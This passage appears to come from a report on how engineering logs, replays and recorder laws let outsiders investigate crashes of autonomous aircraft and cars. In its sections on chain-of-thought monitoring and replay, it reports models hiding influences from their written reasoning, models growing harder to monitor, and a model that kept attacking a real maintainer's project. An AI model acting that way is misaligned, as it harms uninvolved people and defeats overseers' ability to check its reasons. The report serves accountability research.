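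Engineering logs also contain details that a summary would leave out, and nobody can know in advance which ones will matter. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, and the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent US agency, investigated. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the driving system as proprietary and still in development, so the investigators were outsiders reading a company's engineering data.

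Streetsblog USA's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019) quotes the crash investigators' finding that the system sensed Herzberg nearly six seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept changing its label for her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it could not predict her path. A log that kept only the last label would not have shown these changes. The system's designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The investigating agency also published an image from a playback of Uber's data, which Automotive Fleet's *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicles Rely on Humans to Brake in Emergencies* (2018) reproduced. It shows the moment, 1.3 seconds before impact, when the system determined that the car needed to brake hard.

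Customers who receive Foxglove with Hivemind may already be able to open such records. Without a log, outsiders often have to take the operator's word. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) publishes short entries on drone accidents it has not fully investigated, based wholly or largely on what the aircraft's commander reported. The AAIB (2026) warns that the accuracy of these entries "cannot be assured". A raw engineering log would improve on such reports, however hard it was to read.

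The audience for a special outsiders' log would also be hard to define. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, a 2025 paper on what different groups need from explanations, cites interviews in which Hoffman and colleagues found that the groups are not always clearly distinct. An investigator may be a former software engineer, and an injured person's lawyer can hire an engineer.

### Where the engineers' record falls short

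Engineers choose what to log based on what they think might break, and they can leave out data they need to diagnose a failure. In March 2025 a Tekever AR3, a small uncrewed aircraft, pitched down and crashed at Aberporth airport in Wales. The AAIB reports that the aircraft's system recorded the commands from the ground and the demands sent to the servos that move the control surfaces. It apparently did not record the servos' positions. The manufacturer's safety department concluded that a servo had probably failed, but a record of those positions would have been better evidence.

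Outsiders such as regulators and auditors may demand proof that a system meets legal and ethical standards, according to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, a 2025 paper. If the log lacks a field they need, adding it is usually easy and doesn't require a second log. But someone has to ask for the field before an accident, and outsiders rarely take part in design meetings.

A reader also has to know the code. A log may contain the name and value of an internal setting but no description of what it does. After a drone fell from a roof in Britain, investigators sent its logs to the manufacturer for analysis, as DroneDJ's *UK drone crash leads to safety recommendations for pilots* (2020) reported. The drone lost automatic position-holding because of a mismatch between two measurements of its heading, which an outsider might have struggled to find without help.

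Good documentation, an independent expert or an assistant like ARCADE would reduce this dependence. But an assistant can also mislead people. One of the news engineers whom Kareem and colleagues interviewed had tried a chatbot for debugging and said it led to "so many goose chases", though that is one person's experience and the models are improving quickly. Knowing the code also carries a risk. *Explainability for Embedding AI*, a 2025 paper on software developers, suggests that experienced users may turn to explanation tools mainly to confirm what they already suspect. So after a crash, an outsider might find something that the maker's engineers didn't think to look for.

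The maker may also decide how long to keep the log, and may be able to edit it. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who audit AI systems or build tools for auditing them. It reports that companies often left out details such as which version of a model was running or how they had sampled the data. One auditor complained that companies usually let in only "people who are willing to say nice things".

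A contract can set how long the maker must keep the log. If the customer or a third party holds a hash of the file from the moment the aircraft lands, it can detect any later edit. Neither measure needs a separate log, though a hash can't reveal anything the software never recorded.

Human instructions are harder to establish from recorded data. In the Bristol exercise, the recorder's readings all dropped to zero, which showed beyond doubt that the exoskeleton had lost power while its wearer was lifting a box. But the investigators learned from interviews that the wearer had also ignored his manager's advice to take a break and had started work without waiting for a supervisor. They also discovered an earlier scuffle between the wearer and a colleague, but could not be confident whether the wearer had pushed the colleague, partly because muscle-sensor data was missing.

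The Uber crash is a real example of this. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that investigators found the immediate cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road while distracted by a phone. They also blamed the company's weak supervision of its operators and its poor safety culture. Nobody could have found these causes in a list of the labels the car's software assigned to Herzberg.

Defenders of engineering tools are right that investigators always combine sources, and that voice recordings, mission plans and control station logs may hold the missing orders. But relying on those sources weakens the case for a single shared record, because somebody would have to preserve them too and match their clocks.

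A display that the maker's engineers set up can be accurate but misleading, for example if it shows the aircraft's path but leaves out the safer route that the planner rejected. With access to the raw file, outsiders could build their own displays, but few have the staff to do so, and they would find little ready-made help. Of the 390 auditing tools that Ojewale and colleagues catalogued in 2023, well over a hundred were for analysing system performance, and two were for communicating an audit's results to a wider audience.

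One journalist in the same study preferred to work from the outside, because "inside access can actually be a trap". Studying what a system does can reveal more than what a company chooses to show. For an aircraft, the outside evidence would be radar tracks from civil air traffic control or phone video. These can prove where the aircraft went, and so expose a false log, but they can't show which alternatives the planner considered.

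Most of these problems are reasons to change the engineers' log and have other people hold copies, not to build a second log. Considering a particular flight makes it easier to judge what the log can do without those changes.

### An aircraft crosses a no-fly boundary

In another invented case, an uncrewed aircraft is searching an area of desert for a vehicle during an exercise. There is a small town 3 kilometres east of the search area, with a no-fly zone around it. The aircraft spots a vehicle, follows it out of the search area and flies low over the edge of the town. The noise frightens a horse, which throws its rider. The engineers' log contains these eight records:

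| No. | Time | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:58:00 | Start-up: software build 4.7.1, settings file R-22 |
| 2 | 10:31:04 | Detection 57: label "target vehicle", confidence 0.81 |
| 3 | 10:31:05 | Behaviour: "search" ended, "follow" started |
| 4 | 10:31:06 | Data link: operator message received, type 12 |
| 5 | 10:31:07 | Planner: AREA_LIM changed from 1 to 0 |
| 6 | 10:32:40 | Position: crossed eastern edge of search area |
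| 7 | 10:33:10 | Planner: route A, through no-fly zone, cost 3.1; route B, around it, cost 3.4. Choice: A |
| 8 | 10:33:22 to 10:34:02 | Position: inside no-fly zone, height 150 m |

Now suppose that everyone with an interest in the flight gets these records and a good viewer.

| Reader | Question | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Why did the planner go through the zone? | Answered | Record 7: that route had the lower cost |
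| Commander | How likely is it to happen again? | Cannot be answered | The records cover one flight |
| Customer | Was the fault in the maker's software or in our settings? | Needs the maker's help | Record 1 names both, but not how they work together |
| Investigator | When did the aircraft enter the zone, and for how long? | Answered | Record 8: at 10:33:22, for 40 seconds |
| Investigator | What switched off the search-area limit? | Needs the maker's help | Records 4 and 5 are in code |
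| Court | Did a person order the aircraft to follow the vehicle? | Cannot be answered | Record 4 has no sender and no contents |
| Injured rider | Could somebody have stopped it in time? | Cannot be answered | No record of what the operator saw or could do |
| Public | Who approved flying this close to a town? | Cannot be answered | No record of any approval |

The engineer finds the fault almost at once. Route A broke a no-fly rule, so the planner should have rejected it before scoring it, and record 7 proves that the planner did not. The engineer can make the no-fly zone an absolute limit and test the correction that afternoon. The engineer can do all this without knowing what the operator's message was, and so has no reason to find out or to start storing such messages.

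The investigator, however, needs to know what the message does, because it arrived one second before the search-area limit switched off and may have caused that. If a type 12 message can switch off the limit, an operator may have sent the aircraft out of its area. If it is only a routine acknowledgement, the software probably flew the aircraft out by itself. The obvious source is the maker, but its answer will help decide whether the blame falls on its own software or on its customer's operator. An investigator could rely less on the maker by sending a type 12 message to the same software build in a simulator and watching what happens to the limit.

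Something similar can happen with a small police drone. CHIRP's *AAIB-27040 accident report extract* describes one that drifted out of sight over Poole, in southern England, in winds stronger than forecast. One of its two batteries had disconnected shortly after take-off, so the software restricted the drone's top speed. The user documentation apparently did not mention this. A police officer with the complete log might have seen the restriction take effect without knowing that the software was designed to impose it.

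Even a skilled reader could not answer four of the eight questions from the aircraft's records. A better display would not help, because the aircraft never stored the message's contents. An AI assistant might mislead the court if it offered a plausible guess about who gave the order. The control station may have kept the message, and a written flight order may name whoever approved the mission. If neither record survives, the court will have to rely on people's memories.

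### One event and many runs

The commander's question is different because it is about how often the system gets things right, and even a complete log of a single flight couldn't answer that. Engineers measure it over many runs. A common measure for detections is precision, the share of them that are correct. If the software labels 1,000 objects "target vehicle" and 970 of them are target vehicles, its precision is 97%.

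A commander can use that figure to estimate how many of the next thousand detections will be right, but the rider can't use it to find out whether detection 57 was one of the 970 or one of the 30. The rider would need someone to have an image of the vehicle, or the vehicle itself. The confidence of 0.81 in record 2 can't replace that evidence. It would mean an 81% chance of being right only if detections with that score were correct 81% of the time, and Bhatt and colleagues note in their workshop paper that the scores from deep-learning models are often poor guides to the true chance.

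Precision also depends on where the aircraft flies. Suppose the software flags 95% of target vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of all others. On a test range with 100 target vehicles and 900 others, it makes 95 correct detections and 9 false ones, so its precision is 91%. Near a town with 100 target vehicles and 9,900 others, it makes 95 correct detections and 99 false ones, so its precision falls to 49%. The software's maker could truthfully advertise the 91% figure, but a commander who trusted its detections near the town would be wrong about half the time.

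Manoeuvres are harder to score than detections because somebody first has to decide what counts as correct. The maker might count a manoeuvre as correct whenever the planner chose the option with the lowest penalty score. The flight over the town would then be a success, because 3.1 is less than 3.4, but a customer who counts any entry into a no-fly zone as an error would call it a failure. The maker and the customer could publish very different success rates from the same logs.

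Calculating a rate also requires a count of opportunities. After a fatal collision between a Tesla and a truck, the NTSB listed event data recorders as one safety issue and "safety metrics and exposure data" as another. Exposure means how much a system was in use, such as the number of flights near a boundary. One crossing in 400 such flights is a rate of 0.25%. With no crossings in 400 flights, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75% at the usual 95% confidence level. That calculation assumes the flights were alike and the software stayed the same. If a vendor loads new software every few days, most of the 400 flights may have used a version that has since been replaced.

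It can be just as hard to get from single events to a rate. One company interviewed by Bhatt and colleagues was studying software that reads drivers' facial expressions. It used heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected a model's result. Its engineers could interpret the heatmaps for one video, but they could not combine them across 100 million frames, because averaging highlighted pixels from different pictures produces nothing meaningful.

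Decision logs are better suited to counting violations, because a route through a no-fly zone looks the same in every file. But nobody can work out how often an aircraft fails to turn back at the boundary unless the maker also keeps logs of the flights on which it did turn back. Engineers looking for faults have little reason to store hundreds of those.

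## Can a log show why a learned system acted as it did?

In the no-fly zone case, the engineer could explain the aircraft's route in seconds because the log held a penalty score for each route and the planner always picks the route with the lowest score. Suppose the maker replaces that planner with a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions whose settings come from training on examples. The network takes in the same data and outputs a heading. The aircraft flies over the same town, but the log now contains only the heading and has no scores to compare.

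### What happened, how, and why

Someone who asks for an explanation of the flight could want to know what happened, how the software arrived at its output, or why it produced that output instead of another. What happened is the easiest to establish, since position records show that the aircraft spent 40 seconds in the zone. Explaining how the software arrived at its output means tracing the calculation from the inputs, through the intermediate values, to the final heading. Explaining why the aircraft flew over the town instead of round it requires knowing what would have had to be different for it to go round.

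In hand-written software, a log of the steps that led to an action usually also shows the reason for it. Suppose a branch of a behaviour tree sends the aircraft home when its fuel falls below 30%. If the log shows that this branch ran with fuel at 28%, the reader knows why the aircraft turned back and that it would have carried on at 31%. The reader can understand the reason because a person wrote the rule. The rule may still be a bad one, and the log won't show why that person chose 30%.

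A trained network contains no such rule. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written for a group of aerospace, rail and car companies, explains that learned components are hard to certify partly because their behaviour is determined by data, whereas ordinary software follows instructions. A log could store every step of a network's arithmetic, and one step among millions might read 0.42 × 1.9 − 1.31 × 0.6 = 0.012. A reader could check the sum but couldn't tell whether the 0.42 has anything to do with towns, fuel or the colour of sand, so even a complete log of the arithmetic wouldn't show why the system acted as it did.

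Many aircraft will carry both hand-written and learned software. The jet that turned left out of its range had a hand-written planner and a learned tracker, so its log could show why the jet turned but not why the tracker produced the label "unknown aircraft".

### Writing the reason down at the time

An obvious remedy is to make the software record a reason with every decision. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) proposes a design called TRACE that does this by splitting a robot's decision-making into four layers. The first, the perception layer, links each detected object to the sensor readings used to detect it. The second keeps a graph of what the robot has inferred, such as "aisle blocked", with links to the evidence. The third, the action layer, records the options, the reason for the choice, and the conditions under which the robot would have chosen differently. The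 fourth compares the robot's movement with the plan and writes a time-stamped record.

Temel gives an example of a log that would be useful to an investigator. A warehouse robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away and the collision risk is 0.70. The log also records that the robot would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and carried on if the risk had been below 0.2.

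Temel reports that 98.1% of decisions could be reconstructed from the log, but the evaluation is too weak to support much confidence in that figure. It tested 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse, 100 in each of five scenes, with no physical robot and no investigator. A decision counted as reconstructable if the log contained the action, the alternatives and a rationale, whether or not the rationale was true.

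The reported figures are also inconsistent. Temel writes that 23 of the 500 records were not fully reconstructable, which gives a rate of 95.4%, not the reported 98.1%. The results for single scenes include 96.6% and 98.2%, but a yes-or-no measure over 100 decisions can only give whole percentages. Temel programmed the simulation to cut the rationale short in 2% of decisions and to leave the list of conditions unfinished in 2.5%. Together those would spoil about 22 records in 500, close to the 23 reported, so the experiment mostly returned the failure rates that had gone into it. Temel compares TRACE favourably with three other explanation methods, but estimated their scores without running them.

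Temel acknowledges that the tests took place only in simulation and that nobody has checked whether investigators find the records useful. The format may still be worth having, since it added only about 0.12 milliseconds to each decision in the simulation.

Explaining a choice is harder when a network makes it. The robot's stop seems to have come from a rule with thresholds, in which case the rationale restates the rule. But the chain of evidence includes "pedestrian classification", which a network would normally perform. TRACE can record which sensors contributed to that label, but not why the network classified those readings as a person. If a network also picked the action, other software would have to write the rationale, and that rationale could be wrong without the log showing it.

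### Scoring the inputs

The engineers Bhatt and colleagues interviewed used feature importance, also called feature attribution, more than any other scoring method. One version, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the input, collects the network's output for each, and fits a simple formula that is meant to hold only for inputs close to the original. Another version, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory to divide credit for the output among the input's features.

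To illustrate the rule with two inputs, suppose the tracker labelled detection 57 a "target vehicle" based on its heat and shape. The network's confidence is 0.20 with both inputs hidden, 0.30 with heat alone, 0.50 with shape alone and 0.81 with both revealed. Heat adds 0.10 if it is revealed first and 0.31 if it is revealed after shape, an average of 0.205. Shape adds 0.30 if it is revealed first and 0.51 if it is revealed after heat, an average of 0.405. The two averages sum to 0.61, exactly the rise from 0.20 to 0.81.

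Attribution scores are less precise than they look, because they can depend on how the engineer hides an input. A network needs some value for every input, so the engineer has to replace the heat reading with a stand-in, such as zero or the average over the training images, and each stand-in can give different scores. A high score for shape also doesn't show what about the shape mattered. Attribution explains only one output at a time, too. Temel objects that a robot makes hundreds of connected decisions a second, and that explaining each in isolation misses the reasoning that links them.

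Some networks contain attention weights, which control how much each part of the input counts in a calculation. Temel cites work by Jain and Wallace showing that these weights often do not match what caused the output.

Nobody can calculate attribution scores from an ordinary log after a flight. The calculation requires the network and the original input, and anyone who has both could also rerun the network to test a suspected cause directly.

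### Asking a language model to read the log

ARCADE and similar assistants offer explanations in ordinary words. Typically, the software finds records that seem relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer. The software can miss records that matter, and the model can misinterpret the records it gets or generate made-up details.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic reported three incidents in July after an AI-run search of roughly 141,000 transcripts. The search had overlooked a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and one of these contained a fourth incident. Anthropic discovered the gap in August while compiling records for METR, an outside evaluator.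 It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. A pilot in a debrief cannot run a second search like this, and an answer based on incomplete records can sound as confident as one based on all of them.

Even with the right records, identifying the cause of a failure is difficult. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) cites a benchmark called Who&When, which uses logs from teams of AI agents that failed at a task. The best methods using a language model to judge the logs correctly identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the step where things went wrong only 14.2% of the time. The benchmark dates from 2025, so current models would probably do better. Du and Chen also gave such judges records of accidents in which nobody was to blame, and the judges named someone every time.

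### When the system writes out its own reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If such a model flew the aircraft, the log would seem to give the reason for its actions in the model's own words, without a separate assistant having to guess.

Researchers check whether such text is faithful, meaning that it matches what led to the answer, by asking a model a question twice, the second time with a hint towards a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it, and a faithful account would mention the hint. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) notes that hints can change answers without any acknowledgement in the reasoning. It draws partly on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), which tested two models that are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned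 the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Defenders of written reasoning reply that hints make problems easy, whereas on a hard problem the model needs the written steps to reach the answer, so the steps should be informative. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested this with four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families. The researchers intervened in the models' reasoning at three levels of reliance on the text and found failures at all three. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more closely. The two results are compatible, because a model can follow every step it writes and still leave out something that influenced it.

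How much a model leaves out of its written reasoning also depends on its training. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) argues that this reasoning can look like a complete account of the computation, but that training pressures shape what it includes. In models whose reasoning had become less informative, extra training restored much of the information a monitor needs.

The most capable models are tending to leave a less complete record. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people monitor these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives one of the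 measurements in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, reports that models that learn to predict text better in their first stage of training are also better at reasoning without writing it down. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but conclude that this will make the written reasoning of more intelligent models harder to monitor.

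None of this evidence comes from aircraft, and much of it may not apply to them. Foxglove's account of Hivemind describes behaviour trees, and software can log each branch of a tree as it runs. A learned tracker never produces written reasoning that could be lost. The findings would matter if a vendor used a language model to plan missions or interpret an operator's orders. Du and Chen point to language-model planners that already turn instructions into robot actions.

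A model small enough to run on an aircraft would probably be worse than GPT-6 Astra at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so it might need to write more of it down. But there is little time in flight to generate long text, so the aircraft's maker would want the reasoning kept short. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) examined models trained to reason more briefly. Across seven tasks, their shorter reasoning was mostly less useful for predicting how they would answer related questions. They still acknowledged biasing influences about as often as before. Where they did so less often, the decline was larger when training had cut more text.

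### Running the flight again

Replay means running the same software again on recorded inputs. Running it on the original inputs tests whether the record is good enough to reproduce the decision, and changing the inputs can show what the decision depended on.

Suppose the vehicle in detection 57 was towing a trailer. The investigator first runs the software on the unedited recording and confirms that the tracker produces the same label with the same confidence, 0.81. The investigator then edits the trailer out of the images and runs the software again. If the confidence drops to 0.40, too low for the aircraft to start following, then the aircraft followed the vehicle because of the trailer. Reading the log could not have shown this, because it contains only what the software did with the trailer in view.

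Du and Chen write that an exact replay requires fixed network weights, software that gives the same output for the same input, and controlled randomness. Replaying an aircraft's decisions would require more than these three things.

| What someone must keep | Why the replay needs it |
|---|---|
| Software build, network weights and settings file | Another version may choose differently |
| Inputs in the form the software received them | A network that worked from an image can't be re-run on a summary of it |
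| Internal state at the starting point | Earlier detections affect how the tracker labels the next one |
| Random seeds | A seed starts a sequence of random numbers, so the same seed gives the same sequence |
| Arrival time of each message | A track that reached the planner too late could not have affected its choice |
| Processor type and way of running | Tiny rounding differences can tip a close decision |

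Computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Running several jobs on a processor at once can change the order of additions, so Du and Chen run their replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server. If exact replay is impossible, as it often is with a model on another company's servers, they repeat the run many times and report how much the risk of the bad outcome fell, with a margin of error.

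A more serious problem arises when an altered replay departs from the original flight. If the aircraft turned left but the software now turns right, the recorded radar data no longer fit. A simulator has to supply what the sensors would have picked up, and every later step is only as trustworthy as the simulator. The first decision after the change doesn't depend on the simulator, so it is the strongest evidence a replay can give.

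Edited inputs can mislead too. An investigator who removes the trailer may leave a smudge unlike anything in the training images, and the network's output might change because of the smudge. Removing the trailer in several different ways would help rule that out.

A simple replay can also make everyone seem blameless when two causes overlap. Suppose two operators each sent a message that was enough to switch off the search-area limit. If the replay removes only one message, the aircraft still leaves the area, so neither message seems to matter. Du and Chen instead look for the smallest set of changes that would have prevented the outcome. In the simplest case, each member of the set gets a grade of one divided by the size of the set, so each operator's message would get a half. The grades measure how much each cause mattered and need not add up to one. Their method also handles omissions,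 such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, by adding the missing order and running the events again.

The method was tested on teams of language models solving school mathematics problems and on simplified incidents based on public records of robot accidents, but not on aircraft. It works only if the record includes every influence on the decision. For example, a replay could not detect an instruction that an operator shouted across the control room.

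#### A replay of a real incident

AISI used altered replay to investigate an incident in one of its own tests. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity exercise, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. In its written reasoning, the model had called its targets "personas". Someone reading the log could reasonably have concluded that the model attacked because it believed they were characters in the exercise.

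Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that conclusion in October. They took the record up to the moment before the model submitted the code and had the model's work condensed into a summary, as commonly happens in long tasks. They then added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the model was on the real internet, and let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so nobody was at risk.

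The additions did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 still attacked in every run the researchers observed. So the attacks in these replays did not depend on the model lacking evidence that its target was real, even if the log seemed to show otherwise.

Two checks make it unlikely that the model overlooked the additions. The more information the researchers had added, the more likely the model was to answer, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so text in the summary could change its behaviour.

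The result has limits. Every run was a simulation, and the researchers acknowledge that models sometimes reason about whether they are in one. A model may also respond differently to a line in a summary than to evidence it came across itself. All the replays came from a cybersecurity exercise, so they can't show how a model would behave in an aircraft.

### Is a reproducible cause enough?

A replay might show that the aircraft would have stayed out of the town if the vehicle had not been towing a trailer. People disagree about whether an investigator also needs to know why the network reacts to trailers that way.

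Du and Chen would accept a cause without an account of the system's reasons. They want to audit the event, not the model, and they report a cause only if a re-run shows that removing it makes the harm less likely. Accident investigators have long treated machinery this way. The Ariane 5 inquiry, for example, traced the failure to a failed number conversion in the guidance software. An account of a network's reasons may also sound plausible without being accurate. Temel suggests that in safety-critical work an unreliable explanation may be worse than none.

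Winter (2026) disagrees in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that AI which people can't monitor undermines accountability and that AI must not be made more capable in ways that make it harder to scrutinize. One practical reason to agree is that a replay tests only the changes an investigator thinks to make. An image holds thousands of details that could be altered, and a guess at the system's reason helps the investigator choose among them. Järviniemi and colleagues knew which belief to test because the model had written it down. They admit that they can't verify such reasoning, but say it was crucial to understanding the incident. They used it as a lead and then checked it by replay, which seems better than treating it as proof.

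A commander also needs to predict how the aircraft will act on later flights. If the network reacts to trailers, it may also react to long shadows or fuel tankers, and knowing why it reacts to trailers would help to predict that. Hundreds of replays with other vehicles could allow similar predictions without revealing the reason, but only for the kinds of vehicle the replays included.

A court would ask about people's conduct. Du and Chen separate four questions in negligence cases: what duty someone had, whether they breached it, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm followed. A replay can help show whether the breach made a difference. But to decide whether the maker should have trained the network on vehicles with trailers, or whether an officer should have approved the flight after seeing the test results, the court would need to know what those people knew and why they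 went ahead. Any record of their reasons would be in design papers, test reports and emails.

A reproducible cause is stronger evidence of the network's part in the events than any written reason, but it is easier to lose. A written reason survives as long as the log file does. If the maker has deleted build 4.7.1, or kept the labels but discarded the images, nobody can repeat the decision, and the court has only whatever explanation the log contains.

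## How do civil aviation, road vehicles and EU law put records before outsiders?

A company would find it harder to delete build 4.7.1 if an outsider had a right to demand it. Laws on airliners, cars and some AI systems create such rights, but they differ considerably in who can see which records.

| Record | Contents | Where it is and for how long | Who may read it | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
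| Airliner flight recorders | Flight measurements; cockpit sound | On the aircraft: 25 hours of data, and 2 hours of sound (25 on newer aircraft) | Accident investigators | The investigators' report |
| Car event data recorder (US) | Speed, braking and seat-belt use around a crash | In the car, until a later event overwrites it; locked if an airbag fires | The owner, and others with consent or a court order | Nothing |
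| Automated-driving storage (UN Regulation 157) | When the system switched on or off or asked the driver to take over | In the car: 2,500 entries, meant to cover six months | Whoever national law allows | Nothing |
| US crash reports | The company's description of a crash | With the regulator | The regulator | An edited version, every month |
| EU AI Act logs | Events that help people spot risks and monitor the system | With the provider or deployer, for at least six months | Authorities, on request | Nothing |

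### Airliners and Annex 13

The flight data recorder on a newer American airliner must store at least 88 kinds of measurement, including which autopilot modes were on. The cockpit voice recorder stores what the crew said and the sounds around them. Both sit in cases built to survive impact, fire and deep water.

A recorder is little use to someone who can't decode its data, as the investigator of the flight over the desert town found with the "type 12" message. International rules address this in advance by requiring the airline to keep documents that allow investigators to convert the stored numbers into feet, knots and degrees. Investigators can then read the data in their own laboratory. They often consult the manufacturer, but they don't have to rely on it to interpret the data.

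Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, governs accident investigations. The country where the accident happened must normally investigate, through an authority that is independent of the aviation regulator and of anyone else who could interfere. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, who may bring advisers from the manufacturer. In the United States, the NTSB makes the manufacturer and the airline formal "parties" to the investigation. Their engineers help collect the facts because few other people know the aircraft so well, but the NTSB does the analysis and decides the cause. When the YFQ-42A crashed, its builder and its buyer collected the facts, did the analysis and decided the cause.

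Under Annex 13, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The annex restricts the use of cockpit recordings outside the investigation, on the reasoning that pilots and engineers will speak more freely if their words are unlikely to be used against them. The NTSB publishes the relevant parts of the transcript but not the sound. US law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's finding of probable cause as evidence, though they can use its investigators' factual reports.

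An injured passenger can therefore learn what went wrong, but has to go to court for compensation. In Bovens's terms, the investigators question and judge, while other bodies impose any consequences. Even the investigators' safety recommendations are not binding. The US Department of Transportation must reply to NTSB recommendations within 90 days but may refuse them.

The country in charge of an accident investigation should publish its final report within 12 months if it can, and otherwise issue a statement on each anniversary of the accident. That is far slower than the 45 days General Atomics took to announce a cause, but an air force could fix the aircraft in weeks and still publish a full account within the year.

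Independence doesn't help if the record is missing. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. Nobody cut the power to the voice recorder after landing, so its two-hour loop recorded over the emergency. The panel blew out because factory workers had removed it for a repair and put it back without its four bolts. Boeing could find no record of the removal, and the factory's security video had been overwritten too. Investigators worked out what happened from photographs and interviews, and the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour voice recorders that year. A longer recording would have preserved the crew's words but would not have replaced the missing factory paperwork. To trace the jet's left turn to an old map, an investigator would need something closer to that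 paperwork.

### What cars record and what companies report

Most new American cars have an event data recorder. The rules don't require carmakers to install one, but they specify what a recorder must store and require the carmaker to ensure that a tool for reading it is on sale within 90 days of the model's first sale. An investigator or a victim's expert can therefore buy the tool, but under a 2015 law the data belongs to the car's owner or lessee.

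Event data recorders in road vehicles have no required field for what driving software detected or which action it selected, and they have traditionally stored only the five seconds before a crash. In December 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for road vehicles, extended this to 20 seconds. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2025) proposes amending the rule in response to petitions against the change.

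The driving software's own data can be much harder to get at. After a Tesla Model X hit a highway barrier in California in March 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that the car had stored its data in a format only the company could access.

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, closes part of this gap for systems that keep a car in its lane on a motorway while the driver does something else. The car must make a time-stamped entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. The entries show whether a person or the software was driving, but not what the software had detected or why it acted. The data must survive a crash, resist tampering and be readable through a standard interface. Access depends on national law, so a victim might be able to see the record in one country but not in another.

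Newer UN rules for automated driving in general, which a working party approved in draft in January 2026, put more weight on broader evidence from the manufacturer. The manufacturer would have to present a documented case that the system is safe, have its safety management audited, and report on how the vehicles perform in use. This would give the authority that approves the vehicle much more information than a recorder can, but it would not give crash victims access to that information.

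The United States relies more on crash reports. Its Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, applied to 106 named companies in May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026). It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in set conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which a person must supervise. A company must report a crash within five days if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag, or involved striking a pedestrian, a cyclist or another vulnerable road user. For automated driving systems, the five-day rule also covers crashes after which a vehicle had to be towed, and companies report some less serious crashes monthly.

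The company fills in a form and doesn't have to attach the log. NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time, with one hour for an engineer and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer manager. It publishes the reports every month, leaving out personal details and anything companies have claimed as confidential business information, which can include the narrative of what happened.

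The order does not require companies to report near-misses or the total distance their vehicles drive, so readers can count crashes but can't calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The commander had the same difficulty with records of a single flight. NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates.

Several people who commented on the order in 2026 wanted someone to verify the reports. NHTSA declined, saying that requirements such as "cryptographic audit ledgers" were outside the scope of a reporting scheme. It argued that checks would delay the reports, which companies must file on the basis of an allegation, while the evidence is fresh. It also compares the companies' reports with police reports, news stories and complaints. These are reasonable grounds for accepting an unverified first report, but not for leaving later ones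 unverified. On its data page, NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported driver assistance as automated driving, and vice versa. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, complained that the amended order did little about companies that fail to report crashes at all. NHTSA is keeping the order as it is while planning to turn it into a permanent regulation.

### Cruise, October 2023

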